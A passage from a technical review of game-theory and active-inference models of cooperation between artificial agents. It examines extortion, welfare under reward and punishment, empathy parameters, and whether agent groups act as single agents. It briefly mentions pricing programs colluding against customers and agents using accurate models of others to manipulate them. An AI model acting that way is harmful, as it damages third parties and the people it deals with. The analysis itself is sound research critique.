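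Extortion does better outside a single well-mixed population. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) finds that when two separate populations play each other, extortion can become established in the one that evolves more slowly. A platform that rarely changes its bargaining software might resemble the slower population if its users keep adjusting to it. Extortioners also gain if they can recognise each other and cooperate among themselves. According to *The Art of War*, Adami and Hintze showed that zero-determinant strategies are generally unstable but can be effective when players can identify their opponents.

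Extortion also has some experimental support. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people played against computer strategies. When the match was long and people knew that their opponent was a computer, the extortionate strategy earned more than the generous one, and more than half of the extortioners averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given them. The people could learn but, unlike agents in the population models, couldn't be replaced by more successful players, so the result doesn't contradict those models.

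### More cooperation, less welfare

All these models are used to study how common cooperation becomes. Han, Duong and Perc (2024), in *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare*, also measure social welfare, which they define as the population's total payoff minus whatever an outside institution spends to produce cooperation. They simulated 50 agents playing a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1, which are the standard payoffs less 2. Mutual defection gives each agent 0, so positive welfare means the population does better than if everyone defected and nobody intervened.

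In the first model, some cooperators can change another agent's payoff. A punisher gives up 1 to lower a defector's payoff, and a rewarder gives up 1 to raise a cooperator's. Punishment usually produced more cooperation, but reward usually produced more welfare. Welfare typically fell when punishers could take more from defectors while still giving up only 1. If each intervention changes the target's payoff by 3, the combined payoff of a punisher and a defector falls from 1 to −3, while that of a rewarder and an ordinary cooperator rises from 2 to 4. Part of reward's advantage comes from the assumption that the recipient gains more than the rewarder gives up, which raises total payoff whether or not anyone's behaviour changes.

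The results for institutions don't always rely on that assumption. An institution with efficiency a spends θ/a to raise a cooperator's payoff by θ. When a is 0.7, rewards cost more than they deliver, and a reward of 1.2 costs about 1.71. In the simulations, welfare was highest at a reward of about 1.2, when only around half the agents cooperated. The average payoff from the game is roughly equal to the share of cooperators, so welfare per agent is then about 0.5 × (1 + 1.2 − 1.71), or 0.24. A reward of 2 would bring almost everyone to cooperate, but it would cost 2.86 per agent and reduce welfare to 1 + 2 − 2.86 = 0.14. Punishment and reward of the same strength produced equal cooperation, since both change the gap between the payoffs for cooperating and defecting by the same amount. But punishment lowers defectors' payoffs and also costs money, and it led to positive welfare only when the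 institution could impose a loss of more than 2 for each unit it spent.

Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, derive formulas for a similar model. They prove that the best reward is either zero or close to the amount that cancels the advantage of defecting, and that the nonzero optimum approaches this amount as selection becomes stronger. For 100 agents with a benefit of b = 2 and a cost of c = 1, that advantage is about 1.02, so at an efficiency of 0.8 the institution should spend either about 1.28 per cooperator or nothing. When reward and punishment are equally efficient and their efficiency exceeds about 9 per cent, reward gives at least as much welfare as punishment at every level of spending. The best punishment was usually zero, and to find an exception the researchers used a game in which the benefit was 25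 times the cost.

Their accounting may undervalue punishment because the formulas add up welfare only over periods when the population contains both cooperators and defectors. Once everyone cooperates, a threat of punishment costs almost nothing, whereas an institution that rewards cooperators has to keep paying all of them. Including those periods would make punishment compare more favourably.

The cheapest policy can also differ from the one with the highest welfare when agents have fixed neighbours. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations*, simulated 10,000 agents on a square grid, with an institution that paid all cooperators whenever their number fell below a threshold. Among policies that kept at least about 90 per cent of agents cooperating, the payment with the lowest total cost often did not produce the highest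 welfare. When each unit spent delivered more than a unit of reward, welfare rose with spending, so the result depends heavily on the assumed efficiency.

Han, Duong and Perc point out that a population's total payoff does not show how payoffs are distributed. The total also leaves out effects on anyone outside the population, such as the customers of colluding pricing programs.

### Which strategies can appear

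In the example of 20 agents with β = 0.1, the population consists of tit-for-tat players rather than defectors 99.8 per cent of the time, provided that newcomers of both types are equally common and so rare that each one's strategy takes over or disappears before the next arrives.

Adding unconditional cooperation to the possible strategies changes this result. Tit-for-tat players and unconditional cooperators always cooperate with each other, so they earn the same and either can replace the other by chance. A defector earns 40 against an unconditional cooperator and takes over a population of them two times out of three. When all three types of newcomer are equally common, the population spends only 64 per cent of the time at tit for tat and 32 per cent at defection. If unconditional cooperators appear a tenth as often as the others, defection falls to 5 per cent, with the same payoffs as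 in the other two calculations.

Tit for tat is therefore not evolutionarily stable when unconditional cooperation is also a possible strategy, because it meets neither of the definition's two conditions against that strategy. Occasional mistakes would make the two strategies' payoffs differ, but they would also bring back the chains of retaliation.

Population size can also change which agent selection favours. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) applied a copying rule of this kind to language models. Selection in a single group of six favoured the model that contributed least, while a larger population could favour one that contributed its fair share.

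The mutation rule is the hardest part of these models to justify for real software. Stewart and Plotkin drew new strategies with equal probability from all rules based on the last round, and most models give every strategy an equal chance of appearing. Developers instead modify programs that already sell, and some study the programs in use to find one they can exploit. A strategy that random newcomers almost never displace may not last long against one written by a competitor who has read its code.

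## Active-inference agents playing games

Everything an active-inference agent does follows from probabilistic beliefs, and even its goals are expressed as probabilities, whereas agents in evolutionary models carry strategies and need no beliefs about one another. Researchers can easily inspect an active-inference agent's reasoning because they can read off what it expected when it chose to cooperate or defect.

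### Beliefs and variational free energy

A generative model gives the probability p(s) of each hidden state s before the agent observes anything, and the probability p(o | s) of each observation o in that state. It also describes how states change after each action. In a game, the hidden state might be the partner's character, and the observation might be the partner's latest move.

After an observation, the agent chooses new beliefs q(s) to minimise the variational free energy

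F = Σ q(s) ln [q(s) / p(o, s)],

where p(o, s) is p(o | s) times p(s), and the sum runs over the hidden states. The same quantity can be written as

F = D − ln p(o).

D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the agent's beliefs differ from the exact probabilities given by Bayes' rule, and it is zero only if the two are identical. The other term, −ln p(o), is the surprise, which is large when the model assigned the observation a low probability. The agent can't change what it has already observed, so it lowers F by bringing its beliefs closer to the exact probabilities.

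Suppose a stag hunter thinks its partner is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. A reliable partner keeps hunting with probability 0.9, and an unreliable one with probability 0.3. The hunter then sees its partner keep hunting. If it leaves its beliefs at even odds, the free energy F is 0.65. If it raises the probability of a reliable partner to 0.75, as Bayes' rule requires, F falls to its minimum of 0.51. Bayes' rule is easy to apply directly in this example. Free energy is useful when there are too many hidden states to do so, because an agent can lower F step by step without knowing the exact answer.

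### Expected free energy and payoffs

To choose an action, the agent uses expected free energy, which scores each action a by its likely results:

G(a) = −E[ln p*(o)] − I(a).

Here p*(o) is the probability of outcome o under the agent's goals, and E is an average over the outcomes the agent expects from action a. I(a) is the expected information gain, or how much the agent expects the outcome to change its beliefs. Lower scores are better, so the agent favours actions that lead to preferred outcomes or give it information.

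Researchers fit a game into this form by giving each outcome a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its payoff. The standard payoffs become 64 per cent for exploiting the partner, 24 per cent for mutual cooperation, 9 per cent for mutual defection and 3 per cent for being exploited. These probabilities represent how strongly the agent prefers each outcome, not how likely it expects the outcome to be. Their logarithms equal the original payoffs minus a constant, which doesn't affect the agent's choice because it is the same for every action.

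The first term of G is therefore equivalent to expected utility, as Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré (2025) point out in *Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions*. When both actions offer the same information gain, and the agent picks each action with probability proportional to e^(−βG), where β is its precision, active inference is payoff maximisation with noise. If cooperating has an expected payoff advantage of d, the agent cooperates with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), the same formula as in the copying rule for finite populations. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the standard payoffs, d is −1, so the agent cooperates 27 per cent of the time when β is 1 and less than 1 per cent of the time when β is 5.

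An active-inference agent and a payoff maximiser can choose differently when one action is more informative than another. If the agent will see exactly what happened, its expected information gain equals the entropy of its prediction. Entropy measures uncertainty, and for two possible outcomes it runs from 0 when one is certain to ln 2, or 0.69, when the odds are even. In a Stag Hunt with payoffs of 4 for a shared stag, 0 for a failed hunt and 3 for a hare, a payoff maximiser hunts stag only if the probability p that its partner will do so is above ¾. If hunting stag reveals the partner's choice and hunting hare reveals nothing about it, an active-inference agent hunts stag when 4p plus the entropy exceeds 3, which requires p to be above only 0.58.

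The agent takes this extra risk even if the hunters will never meet again, so it isn't trying to raise its future payoffs. The size of the effect depends on the units of payoff. If every payoff were ten times larger, the threshold would be 0.74, while a payoff maximiser would still need ¾. The game doesn't determine how much payoff a unit of information is worth, so the agent's designer has to choose.

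### Two identical learners

*An analytical model of active inference in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Demekas, Heins and Klein, 2023) describes two identical agents playing the game with the standard payoffs. Each agent remembers only the last outcome, looks one round ahead and chooses the action with the lower expected free energy. For each combination of last outcome and own action, it has a belief, initially at even odds, about whether its partner will cooperate in the coming round.

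At first, defecting has an expected payoff of 3 and cooperating has one of 2, so both agents defect. Each then learns that defecting after mutual defection leads to more mutual defection. With learning rate η, after n such rounds each agent believes its chance y of exploiting its partner is 0.5/(1 + ηn).

The expected payoff from defecting is 2 + 2y, which never drops below the 2 that the agent expects from cooperating, so payoffs alone would never make it cooperate. But the agent hasn't tried cooperating, so the outcome of cooperating has the maximum entropy of 0.69, while the outcome of defecting becomes more and more predictable. The agent switches to cooperating when y falls to about 0.14, after roughly 2.5/η rounds. Demekas and colleagues say their model leaves out the usual information-seeking terms, but the entropy in their score has the same effect.

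Because the agents are identical, they switch to cooperation in the same round and get 3 each. Neither has yet learned what happens when it defects after mutual cooperation, so both try it. Defecting would earn an agent 4 if its partner cooperated, but because both defect, they get 2 each. They then cooperate again, and keep alternating until each has learned that it can't exploit a cooperating partner either. After that, both cooperate permanently.

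Both switching times are inversely proportional to the learning rate. Demekas and colleagues put the second at 1.5 times the first, but their equations imply 3 times. The second phase requires as much evidence as the first, but only every other round provides it, so the second phase lasts twice as long. At a learning rate of 0.3, the switches come after about 8 and 25 rounds.

When the researchers stopped one trained agent from learning and paired it with a partner that moved at random, it played win-stay, lose-shift. During training, though, neither agent had met a partner that acted differently from itself, so each had learned that its partner's move always matches its own. This is true only because they are copies. An agent that treated its partner's move as fixed would still gain 1 by defecting. The threat of later retaliation can't explain the cooperation either, because the agents look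 only one round ahead. The copy-checking programs also cooperate with copies of themselves, but they verify the match by reading code.

The result also depends on the payoffs. If the sucker's payoff were −1 instead of 1, cooperating would have an expected payoff of 1, and the entropy would raise its value only to 1.69. Defecting is always worth at least 2, so the agents would defect forever. The game would still be a Prisoner's Dilemma, and grim trigger would sustain cooperation at the same discount factor, because its threshold doesn't depend on the sucker's payoff.

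### When one agent learns faster

If the learning rates differ, the faster learner tries cooperation first, while its partner is still defecting. The faster learner gets a payoff of 1 and becomes less likely to try again, while the slower learner gets 4 and becomes more likely to defect. The pair returns to mutual defection and reaches lasting cooperation only if their later attempts to cooperate happen to coincide.

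Each attempt to cooperate that the other agent doesn't match makes the next attempt less likely. At a learning rate of 0.3, four such attempts lower the value of cooperating (payoff plus entropy) to 1.99. Defecting is worth at least 2, so the agent never cooperates again.

In the simulations, agents with similar learning rates were generally more likely to cooperate, but the pattern was irregular because a small change in one rate can affect whether both agents try to cooperate at the same time. Adding some randomness to the agents' choices led to cooperation for more pairs of learning rates. An agent that sometimes cooperates by chance can discover a willing partner that it would otherwise have given up on.

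### Separate beliefs about each opponent

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give each agent a separate belief about how likely each opponent is to cooperate. With three players, each agent tracks three tendencies, including its own, instead of eight combinations of moves. It knows its own payoffs but not the other players' payoffs.

The agents played Chicken for 500 rounds and then one of several Stag Hunts for about 500 more, with 50 trials per condition. In Chicken, three-player groups always settled on one defector and two cooperators. The payoffs in the Stag Hunts were 4 for a successful hunt, 1 for a failed one, 3 for a hare if both others hunted stag, and 2 for a hare otherwise. The table also gives how likely each partner must be to hunt stag for an agent to gain by joining in, if the partners choose independently.

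| Three-player Stag Hunt | Probability needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two hunters are enough | 0.19 | All three hunt stag in every trial |
| All three must hunt | 0.71 | Nobody hunts stag in any trial |
| All three must hunt, and a hare is always worth 2 | 0.58 | Nobody hunts stag in most trials; all do in the rest |

Groups reached full cooperation when they played the version needing two hunters before the version needing three. Playing the easier game first gave each agent reason to expect the others to hunt stag. Lowering the reward for catching a hare, which works as a penalty for defecting, was less effective.

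A much simpler rule, in which each agent chooses the best reply to what the others did in the previous round, gives the same results for the first two games and for the two played in sequence. The agents start from the outcome of Chicken, with one defector and two cooperators. If two hunters are enough, the cooperators continue and the defector joins them. If all three must hunt, the defector switches to stag in the same round that the other two stop hunting it, and then stops in the next round. After the easier game, all three are already hunting stag, so none has a reason to stop in the harder one.

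The best-reply rule doesn't predict how the agents behave in the two-player Stag Hunt. One agent begins by cooperating and the other by defecting, so under best reply they would swap roles forever. The active-inference agents also swapped roles at first, but then became uncertain about each other and settled on one equilibrium, usually the one where both hunt the stag. Best reply also doesn't predict the minority of groups that cooperated under the penalty. Gradual learning and random choice therefore seem to matter, though other learning models have those features too.

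The printed payoffs for Chicken are inconsistent. The text ranks mutual cooperation above being exploited (T > R > S > P), but the two-player matrix gives 2 for mutual cooperation and 3 for being exploited. Exactly one agent defects in every pure equilibrium under either version, so the starting point of the Stag Hunts should be the same. But the error affects the claim that the three-player equilibrium is not socially optimal. With the stated ordering, one defector and two cooperators get a total of 8, while three cooperators get 9. With the printed numbers, the totals would be 10 and 6.

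### Free-energy equilibria

Hyland and others proposed the free-energy equilibrium in 2024 as a counterpart to Nash equilibrium for agents with limited reasoning ability. In a free-energy equilibrium, no agent can lower its own free-energy score if only it changes strategy. *A Computational Perspective on Incentives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Hyland, 2026) develops the idea from a model in which agents trade payoff against the mental effort of departing from their prior beliefs and habits.

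In the simplest case, an agent maximises its expected payoff minus 1/β times the divergence between its choice probabilities and its habits. It does best by multiplying its habitual odds of cooperating by e^(βd), where d is again the payoff advantage of cooperating. Suppose two agents in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma habitually cooperate 90 per cent of the time. When β is 1, their odds of cooperating fall from 9 to about 3.3, so each still cooperates with probability 0.77. When β is 5, that probability is 0.06. As β grows, habits matter less and the equilibrium approaches mutual defection, the game's only Nash equilibrium. With uniform habits, the formula reduces to noisy payoff maximisation.

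Cooperation in a free-energy equilibrium can therefore come from habit alone, and it may disappear if the agents become better at pursuing their payoffs. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues read the original proposal as suggesting that cooperation could emerge as agents jointly minimise free energy. In their Stag Hunts, however, groups that ended up hunting hare had a higher total expected free energy than groups hunting stag, and no agent could improve the outcome alone. This result matters for whether a group can count as a single agent that minimises free energy.

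### Agents that weigh a partner's outcomes

Albarracin, Mikeda and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, change what the agents value. Each agent scores an action by

G = (1 − λ)G_self + λG_other,

where G_other is the score that the agent expects for its partner, and λ, the empathy parameter, runs from 0 for a selfish agent to 1 for a fully altruistic one. Some of the printed formulas leave the agent's own action out of G_other. Empathy could not then favour either action, but the calculation of the cooperation threshold includes it.

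With the standard payoffs, defecting raises an agent's payoff by 1 and lowers its partner's by 2, whatever the partner does. The agent therefore cooperates if 2λ exceeds 1 − λ, or λ is above ⅓. Albarracin and colleagues use payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, which put the threshold at 0.2 against a defector and 0.4 against a cooperator. Their basic agents expect a selfish partner, so the lower threshold applies. Between agents with equal empathy, mutual cooperation rose from 1 per cent of rounds when λ was 0.1 to 78 per cent at 0.3 and 97 per cent at 0.4.

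Empathy helps both agents only if both have enough of it. When one agent had an empathy parameter λ of 0.5 and the other 0.1, both cooperated in only 10 per cent of rounds. Less empathic agents generally exploited more empathic ones. If λ is 0 for one agent and 1 for the other, the selfish agent gets the temptation payoff and the altruist gets the sucker's payoff.

Pairs with high empathy quickly returned to cooperation after an accidental defection, which Albarracin and colleagues compare to apology and forgiveness. But an agent well above the threshold cooperates regardless of what its partner did, so it is as easy to exploit as the unconditional cooperators in evolutionary models. Albarracin and colleagues suggest letting λ fall when a partner keeps defecting, but they keep it fixed in their simulations.

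When agents learned each other's tendencies from experience, mutual cooperation fell slightly, from 45.0 to 43.2 per cent at a λ of 0.2. The direction of this change fits the thresholds, since an agent that discovers its partner is cooperative needs more empathy to resist exploiting it. With the standard payoffs this effect should vanish, because defecting gains the agent 1 point whether its partner is cooperative or uncooperative.

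### Planning further ahead

Agents that planned three rounds ahead usually cooperated less than agents that planned one round ahead. The table gives the share of rounds in which two agents with the same λ both cooperated.

| λ | Planning one round ahead | Planning three rounds ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.4% | 3.8% |
| 0.2 | 25.5% | 25.8% |
| 0.3 | 78.2% | 59.7% |
| 0.4 | 97.0% | 78.8% |
| 0.5 | 99.7% | 88.6% |
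| 0.7 | 100.0% | 96.5% |

Albarracin and colleagues explain that the temptation to defect accumulates over the planned rounds. They conclude that an AI system may become less cooperative if it becomes more capable without caring more about others.

More random choices would explain the results at least as well as a stronger temptation to defect. A stronger temptation should also have reduced cooperation at a λ of 0.1, where cooperation rose, and at 0.2, where it hardly changed. Two agents choosing at random would both cooperate in 25 per cent of rounds, and longer planning moved the other results in the table towards that figure. The planner averages its scores over the three rounds without adjusting its precision to compensate, so the immediate difference between cooperating and defecting counts for less and choices become more random. This probably accounts for part of the effect.

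The planners also expect little reward for cooperating, because they simulate future rounds with a selfish partner that defects whether or not they cooperate. Their simulations therefore leave out the rewards and punishments that sustain cooperation in repeated games, however far ahead they plan.

### Predicting a partner without caring about it

Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, built a planner that models its partner's beliefs but scores outcomes only by its own preferences. At each step of a plan, it estimates the partner's beliefs, predicts the partner's action, and evaluates its own actions in response. It keeps its own beliefs separate from those it attributes to the partner, so it can represent a mistaken partner.

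In one test, two agents in opposite corners of a 3×3 grid had to swap places. The shortest route for each ran through the centre, and if they collided, they stayed stuck. Two ordinary planners collided. When one agent could model the other, it predicted that its partner would take the centre, so it went around. In a second test, both agents knew of the same apple. The agent that modelled its partner searched elsewhere and found another apple, so both agents ate.

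Neither test required concern for the partner, since colliding or reaching the apple second would have been bad for the planner too. The same planner would still defect in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. The comparison with the empathy model supports Hammond and colleagues' view that better prediction should reduce miscoordination more reliably than it reduces conflict.

Pitliya and colleagues show single runs and report no averages. Their planner knew its partner's goals in advance, and only one agent in each pair could model the other. Two agents that modeled each other might do worse, because both might leave the known apple alone if each expected the other to take it.

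### Preferences, scale and simpler learners

In all four simulation studies, the researchers set the agents' preferences by hand. The models describe how an agent pursues its goals, but not how it acquires them or whether they match anyone's values. Albarracin and colleagues warn that an agent with little concern for others could use accurate beliefs about them to manipulate them.

The games are also very small. An agent with two actions must compare 8 plans to look three rounds ahead, but more than a million to look 20 ahead. Pitliya and colleagues reduce the work by discarding unlikely branches, though it still grows exponentially with the number of agents. Planning in a realistic setting would need approximations, and the exact results might not hold under them.

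None of the four studies compares its agents with a standard simple learner on the same game. One possible baseline is fictitious play, in which an agent estimates each opponent's strategy by averaging that opponent's past moves, then chooses the best reply. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, such an agent always defects, because its estimate of the opponent's move doesn't depend on its own move.

A different simple learner could reproduce the cooperation that Demekas and colleagues found. It would learn the same beliefs as their agents but maximise expected payoff, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. At first it expects 1.5 from cooperating and 1 + 4y from defecting, where y is its estimate of the probability that its partner cooperates if the agent defects. It therefore switches from defecting to cooperating when y falls below ⅛. Two identical learners of this kind would then alternate and finally settle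 on cooperation, even though neither values information. With these payoffs, this result depends on each agent predicting its partner's move conditional on its own, and on the partner being a copy.

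## When a group of agents can be described as one agent

Each active-inference agent in the games above has its own beliefs and preferences. Some proponents of active inference claim that a group of such agents is itself an agent, much as cells make up an organ and organs make up a body. If they are right, people could ask what a group of programs is trying to bring about and whether anyone wants that, as they do about a single program. In *Spin glass systems as collective active inference*, Heins, Klein and colleagues (2022) noted that researchers had done little to test the claim even on one specific system, so they built a system in which they could check it exactly.

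### The boundary of a group

A Markov blanket is the set of variables that separates a system from its surroundings, in the sense that the inside and the outside are statistically independent given the state of the blanket. The blanket's sensory states influence the inside but aren't influenced by it, and its active states influence the outside but aren't influenced by it. According to the free energy principle, the general theory behind active inference, any system that keeps such a boundary stable behaves as if it were minimising variational free energy, and so as if it had beliefs about its surroundings.

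Suppose ten programs run a warehouse. One gateway passes customers' orders to them, and another sends out their deliveries. Someone who knows all the traffic through both gateways can't predict the programs' behavior any better by learning more about the customers. If one program can also read reviews on the web, the gateways alone no longer form a Markov blanket, and the reviews have to count as sensory states too.

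A group therefore has a blanket if everything that crosses its boundary passes through variables someone can list, and the boundary persists while the members act. *As One and Many* (Waade, Olesen and colleagues, 2025) adds two conditions for working out what such a group "believes". The modeller must be able to name a plausible generative model of the group's environment, and different models must lead to visibly different behaviour. Cells in a body have fairly fixed boundaries, but *An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence* (Kaufmann, Gupta and Taylor, 2021) notes that the boundaries between people are often temporary and overlapping. Software agents that join and leave tasks probably resemble people more than cells in this respect.

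### Spins that infer together

Heins and colleagues started from the spin glass, a model from the physics of magnets in which each unit points up (+1) or down (−1) and influences its neighbours. They made every unit an active-inference agent. An agent sees which way its neighbours point and believes that they all reflect a single hidden state, which is also up or down. Its sensory precision γ determines how reliable it takes them to be. It expects each neighbour to match the hidden state with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2γ)), which is 0.73 when γ is 0.5. Let Δ be the number of neighbours pointing up minus the number pointing down. If the agent has no initial leaning, Bayes' rule gives

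P(hidden state is up) = 1/(1 + e^(−2γΔ)).

The agent then points up with exactly this probability. Its action broadcasts its belief, and its neighbours treat the action as evidence in turn.

Physicists already used the same formula to simulate magnets. Every arrangement of spins has an energy, which is lower when more neighbours agree. With equal precisions and no initial leanings, this energy is −γ times the sum, over all neighbouring pairs, of the product of their spins. When agents follow the formula one at a time, the group samples each arrangement with a long-run probability proportional to e^(−energy), although no agent calculates the energy of the whole group.

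Three agents that all see each other, with γ = 0.5, have an energy of −1.5 in the two arrangements where all three agree and 0.5 in the other six. They therefore all agree 71 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent if they pointed at random. If one agent is held fixed at "up", the other two both point up 71 per cent of the time, and each one individually points up 81 per cent of the time. These are the correct conditional probabilities given the fixed agent, so the group has in effect applied Bayes' rule to a piece of data. A Boltzmann machine, a type of neural network from the 1980s, makes inferences in the same way. Heins and colleagues show that the match is exact even if agents trust some neighbours more than others.

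However, the group infers only the state of its own members. When no agent is held fixed, the three have nothing to agree about, but they still agree 71 per cent of the time because each treats the others as independent sources of evidence when they are partly echoing it. The group also doesn't choose actions. Heins and colleagues therefore call it a passive agent, and they see a conflict with the claim that active inference occurs at every level.

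The equivalence also holds only under narrow conditions. Two agents with γ = 0.5 that take turns agree 73 per cent of the time. If they update simultaneously, each responds to the other's previous state, and in the long run they agree only half the time, whatever the value of γ. The result also requires any two neighbours to trust each other equally, and every agent to assume that a single hidden state produces everything it observes. Groups of software agents, which often work in parallel and take instructions from a few central agents, would rarely meet these conditions. De Vries (2026), who wants to build robot teams on this principle, argues more cautiously in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* that coupled agents can be described as a higher-level agent if they are coupled and averaged in suitable ways.

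### Fitting a model to a group from outside

Psychologists often estimate how a person makes decisions by recording what the person sees and does, then finding the model that best explains the record. Waade and colleagues applied this method to simulated groups of 4 to 100 active-inference agents. Each group chose repeatedly among three gambles, one of which gave the generally preferred result 80 per cent of the time and the others 20 per cent. The members knew these odds from the start. One program passed each result to all the members, and another turned their votes into the group's choice, so the group was designed to have a Markov blanket.

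The researchers then estimated the group's action precision, which measures how consistently it picks the option that the fitted model rates best.

| Members | How votes become a choice | Group's estimated precision |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | At random, in proportion to votes | Same as each member's |
| Same preferences, different precisions | At random, in proportion to votes | Rises with the members' average, but more slowly |
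| Same preferences | Most votes wins | Much higher, especially in large groups |
| Different preferences | At random, in proportion to votes | Much lower |

The voting rule matters because it can cancel out individual errors. Suppose 100 members choose among three gambles, and each member picks the best one half the time and each of the other two a quarter of the time. Under proportional voting, the group also picks the best gamble half the time. If the gamble with the most votes wins and the members err independently, the group picks the best one more than 99 per cent of the time.

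The low precision in the last row can arise even when each member consistently pursues its own preference, because their votes can cancel out. From outside, a group of careful members who want different things can look just like a group of careless members who want the same thing. Waade and colleagues mention that a group with no preference between the results would also appear to have very low precision.

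### A fish school that finds the dark

A group might also be described as having beliefs when its members have none. Heins (2026), in *Collective Sensing as Emergent Bayesian Inference*, studied a simulated school of golden shiners, small fish that prefer dim water. No fish can tell which direction is darker. Each one swims more slowly where it is dark and follows its neighbours, yet the school tends to stay in the dark regions, and larger schools do so more successfully.

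Heins wrote a generative model for the school, in which the hidden state is the direction and steepness of the change in darkness, and the observations are the fish's speeds. If one fish is slower than another, the water is probably darker near the slower fish. Comparing two fish shows the change only along the line between them, so the model needs at least a third fish off that line. The model estimates the change in each of several overlapping patches of water and combines the estimates, giving more weight to the more certain ones.

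For 64 fish, the estimated direction at the centre of the school had an average cosine of 0.97 with the true direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. For 256 fish the average was 0.54, since direction can vary a good deal across a large school. Swapping speeds among nearby fish in the schools of 64 reduced the average from 0.97 to about 0.01. The model was also overconfident. In schools of 128, the squared errors of the patch estimates averaged almost three times the model's predicted values.

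The accuracy of the estimate is weak evidence that the school uses it, because Heins's program calculated the estimate from the fish's speeds, and the simulation makes those speeds depend on light. The school's movement is more relevant evidence. Heins predicted the school's next heading from the estimate and the previous direction of travel, and the predictions matched the actual movement better than shuffled ones did, especially in small schools. A fitted relation between the accuracy of these predicted headings and time spent in the dark explained about 90 per cent of the variation between school sizes. But Heins selected the model using the same runs, and he says new simulations are needed.

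### Shared goals

Kaufmann and colleagues tested which abilities help a group perform well by placing two agents on a ring of 60 cells. Each agent had its own target and one it shared with its partner, all equally desirable. An agent could sense a one-bit chemical signal and move one cell at a time, but it had to infer where it was. The researchers ran four versions: a baseline, one with theory of mind (inferring the partner's beliefs), one with goal alignment, and one with both. They used free energy to measure the performance of each agent and of the pair.

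Each added ability improved the pair's performance, most clearly when what was best for an agent was also best for the pair. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that alignment emerged from the agents' interactions, without outside incentives. This conclusion seems too strong, because they supplied the shared target and built goal alignment into two of the four versions. They describe the simulations as exploratory, not as tests of a hypothesis.

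*A Variational Approach to Scripts* describes a more general view that a group's free-energy minimum coincides with that of each member if the members have similar enough generative models. This shared minimum concerns how well beliefs fit observations and doesn't guarantee good choices. In Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' simulations, for example, some groups got stuck hunting hare. Waade and colleagues add that nobody knows whether a group's free energy under its own model equals the sum of its members' free energies.

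### Collective free energy and Nash equilibria

Bouchaffra, Ykhlef and colleagues (2026) propose a "game-theoretic free energy principle" in their preprint *A Collective Variational Principle Unifying Bayesian Inference, Game Theory, and Thermodynamics*. They claim that stationary points of a group's collective free energy are approximate Nash equilibria, where no member could gain much by changing its strategy alone.

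They assume that each agent minimises its own variational free energy, which serves as a negative payoff. Every subset of agents, or coalition, has an energy equal to minus the value its members can produce together. Decisions are noisy, and a higher β means less noise. The collective free energy of a probability distribution P over coalitions is

F(P) = average energy − (entropy of P)/β.

Their first theorem states that F is lowest when each coalition's probability is proportional to e^(−β × energy). This is a standard result in statistical physics, and the proof is sound. Their second theorem states that an agent that deviates from this distribution can improve its own free energy only by an amount that shrinks towards zero as β grows. But the proof shows only that a deviation can't lower the group's total energy by much, not that this limits how much the agent can improve its own free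 energy. That conclusion would follow if all agents had the same payoff.

The theorem, as stated, fails in social dilemmas, where individual and collective interests diverge. A follow-up by the same group, *Coalition Free Energy and Adaptive Precision in Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2026), defines a coalition's value as the highest total payoff its members can reach together. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the standard payoffs, two agents can reach 6 by cooperating, while one agent alone can get at most 4. As β grows, the distribution concentrates on the pair, and therefore on mutual cooperation. But each agent gains 1 by defecting, however large β is. The follow-up repeats the theorem's claim, so it doesn't count as an independent check.

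In the preprint, Bouchaffra and colleagues also predict that an agent's influence on its group is greatest when its senses are moderately precise, and they report that simulations of neurons, fish and learning agents confirm this. However, all three simulations evaluate the same formula, which includes a penalty the researchers added for high precision. Without it, influence would keep rising. For the fish and the learning agents, they chose the size of the penalty to put the peak where they report it. For the neurons, the printed numbers give a peak at a precision of about 3.15, not the reported 0.71. In the follow-up, which uses recorded paths of vehicles at Swiss roundabouts, agents that adjust their own precision do about as well as agents with the best fixed setting. This result may be useful to engineers, but it doesn't test the claim about equilibria.

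### Aligned members and the group's apparent goals

The two agents discussed earlier defect against each other while faithfully serving different principals. Someone who modelled the pair as a single agent and inferred its preferences from its behaviour would conclude that it prefers mutual defection, although neither principal does.

Replacing the members may not be the best remedy. In the simulations by Waade and colleagues, similar members formed an erratic group or an almost perfectly consistent one, depending on how their votes were counted. An overseer would therefore need to test a group with the decision rule it will use. Consistency isn't always desirable. Choosing the option with the most votes cancels out members' independent errors, but if all members share the same mistaken idea of what people want, the group will pursue it reliably.

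A sceptic could object that such group agents exist only in the modeller's description, since the modeller decides where the group's boundary lies and which models to try. Waade and colleagues acknowledge that there are infinitely many possible models and that a group need not have a suitable model of its environment. A goal attributed to a group may therefore reflect the modeller's choices more than anything in the group.

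A single program's payoffs, like a group's, only summarise what its choices tend towards. Describing either as an agent is useful if the description predicts something that the modeller didn't build in. Heins proposes a test along these lines for a model that treats a school of fish as one agent. The researcher first fixes a rule for reading the school's supposed belief from the physical state of the fish, then uses it to read the belief before and after the fish swim for a while. Separately, the researcher updates the first belief by the model's own rules of inference. If the updated belief matches the second reading across many situations, with the reading rule unchanged, the belief corresponds to something in the school. Heins hasn't yet run this test, which would require finding the feature of the school that stores the memory his model relies on.

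## Simulations of agents that learn

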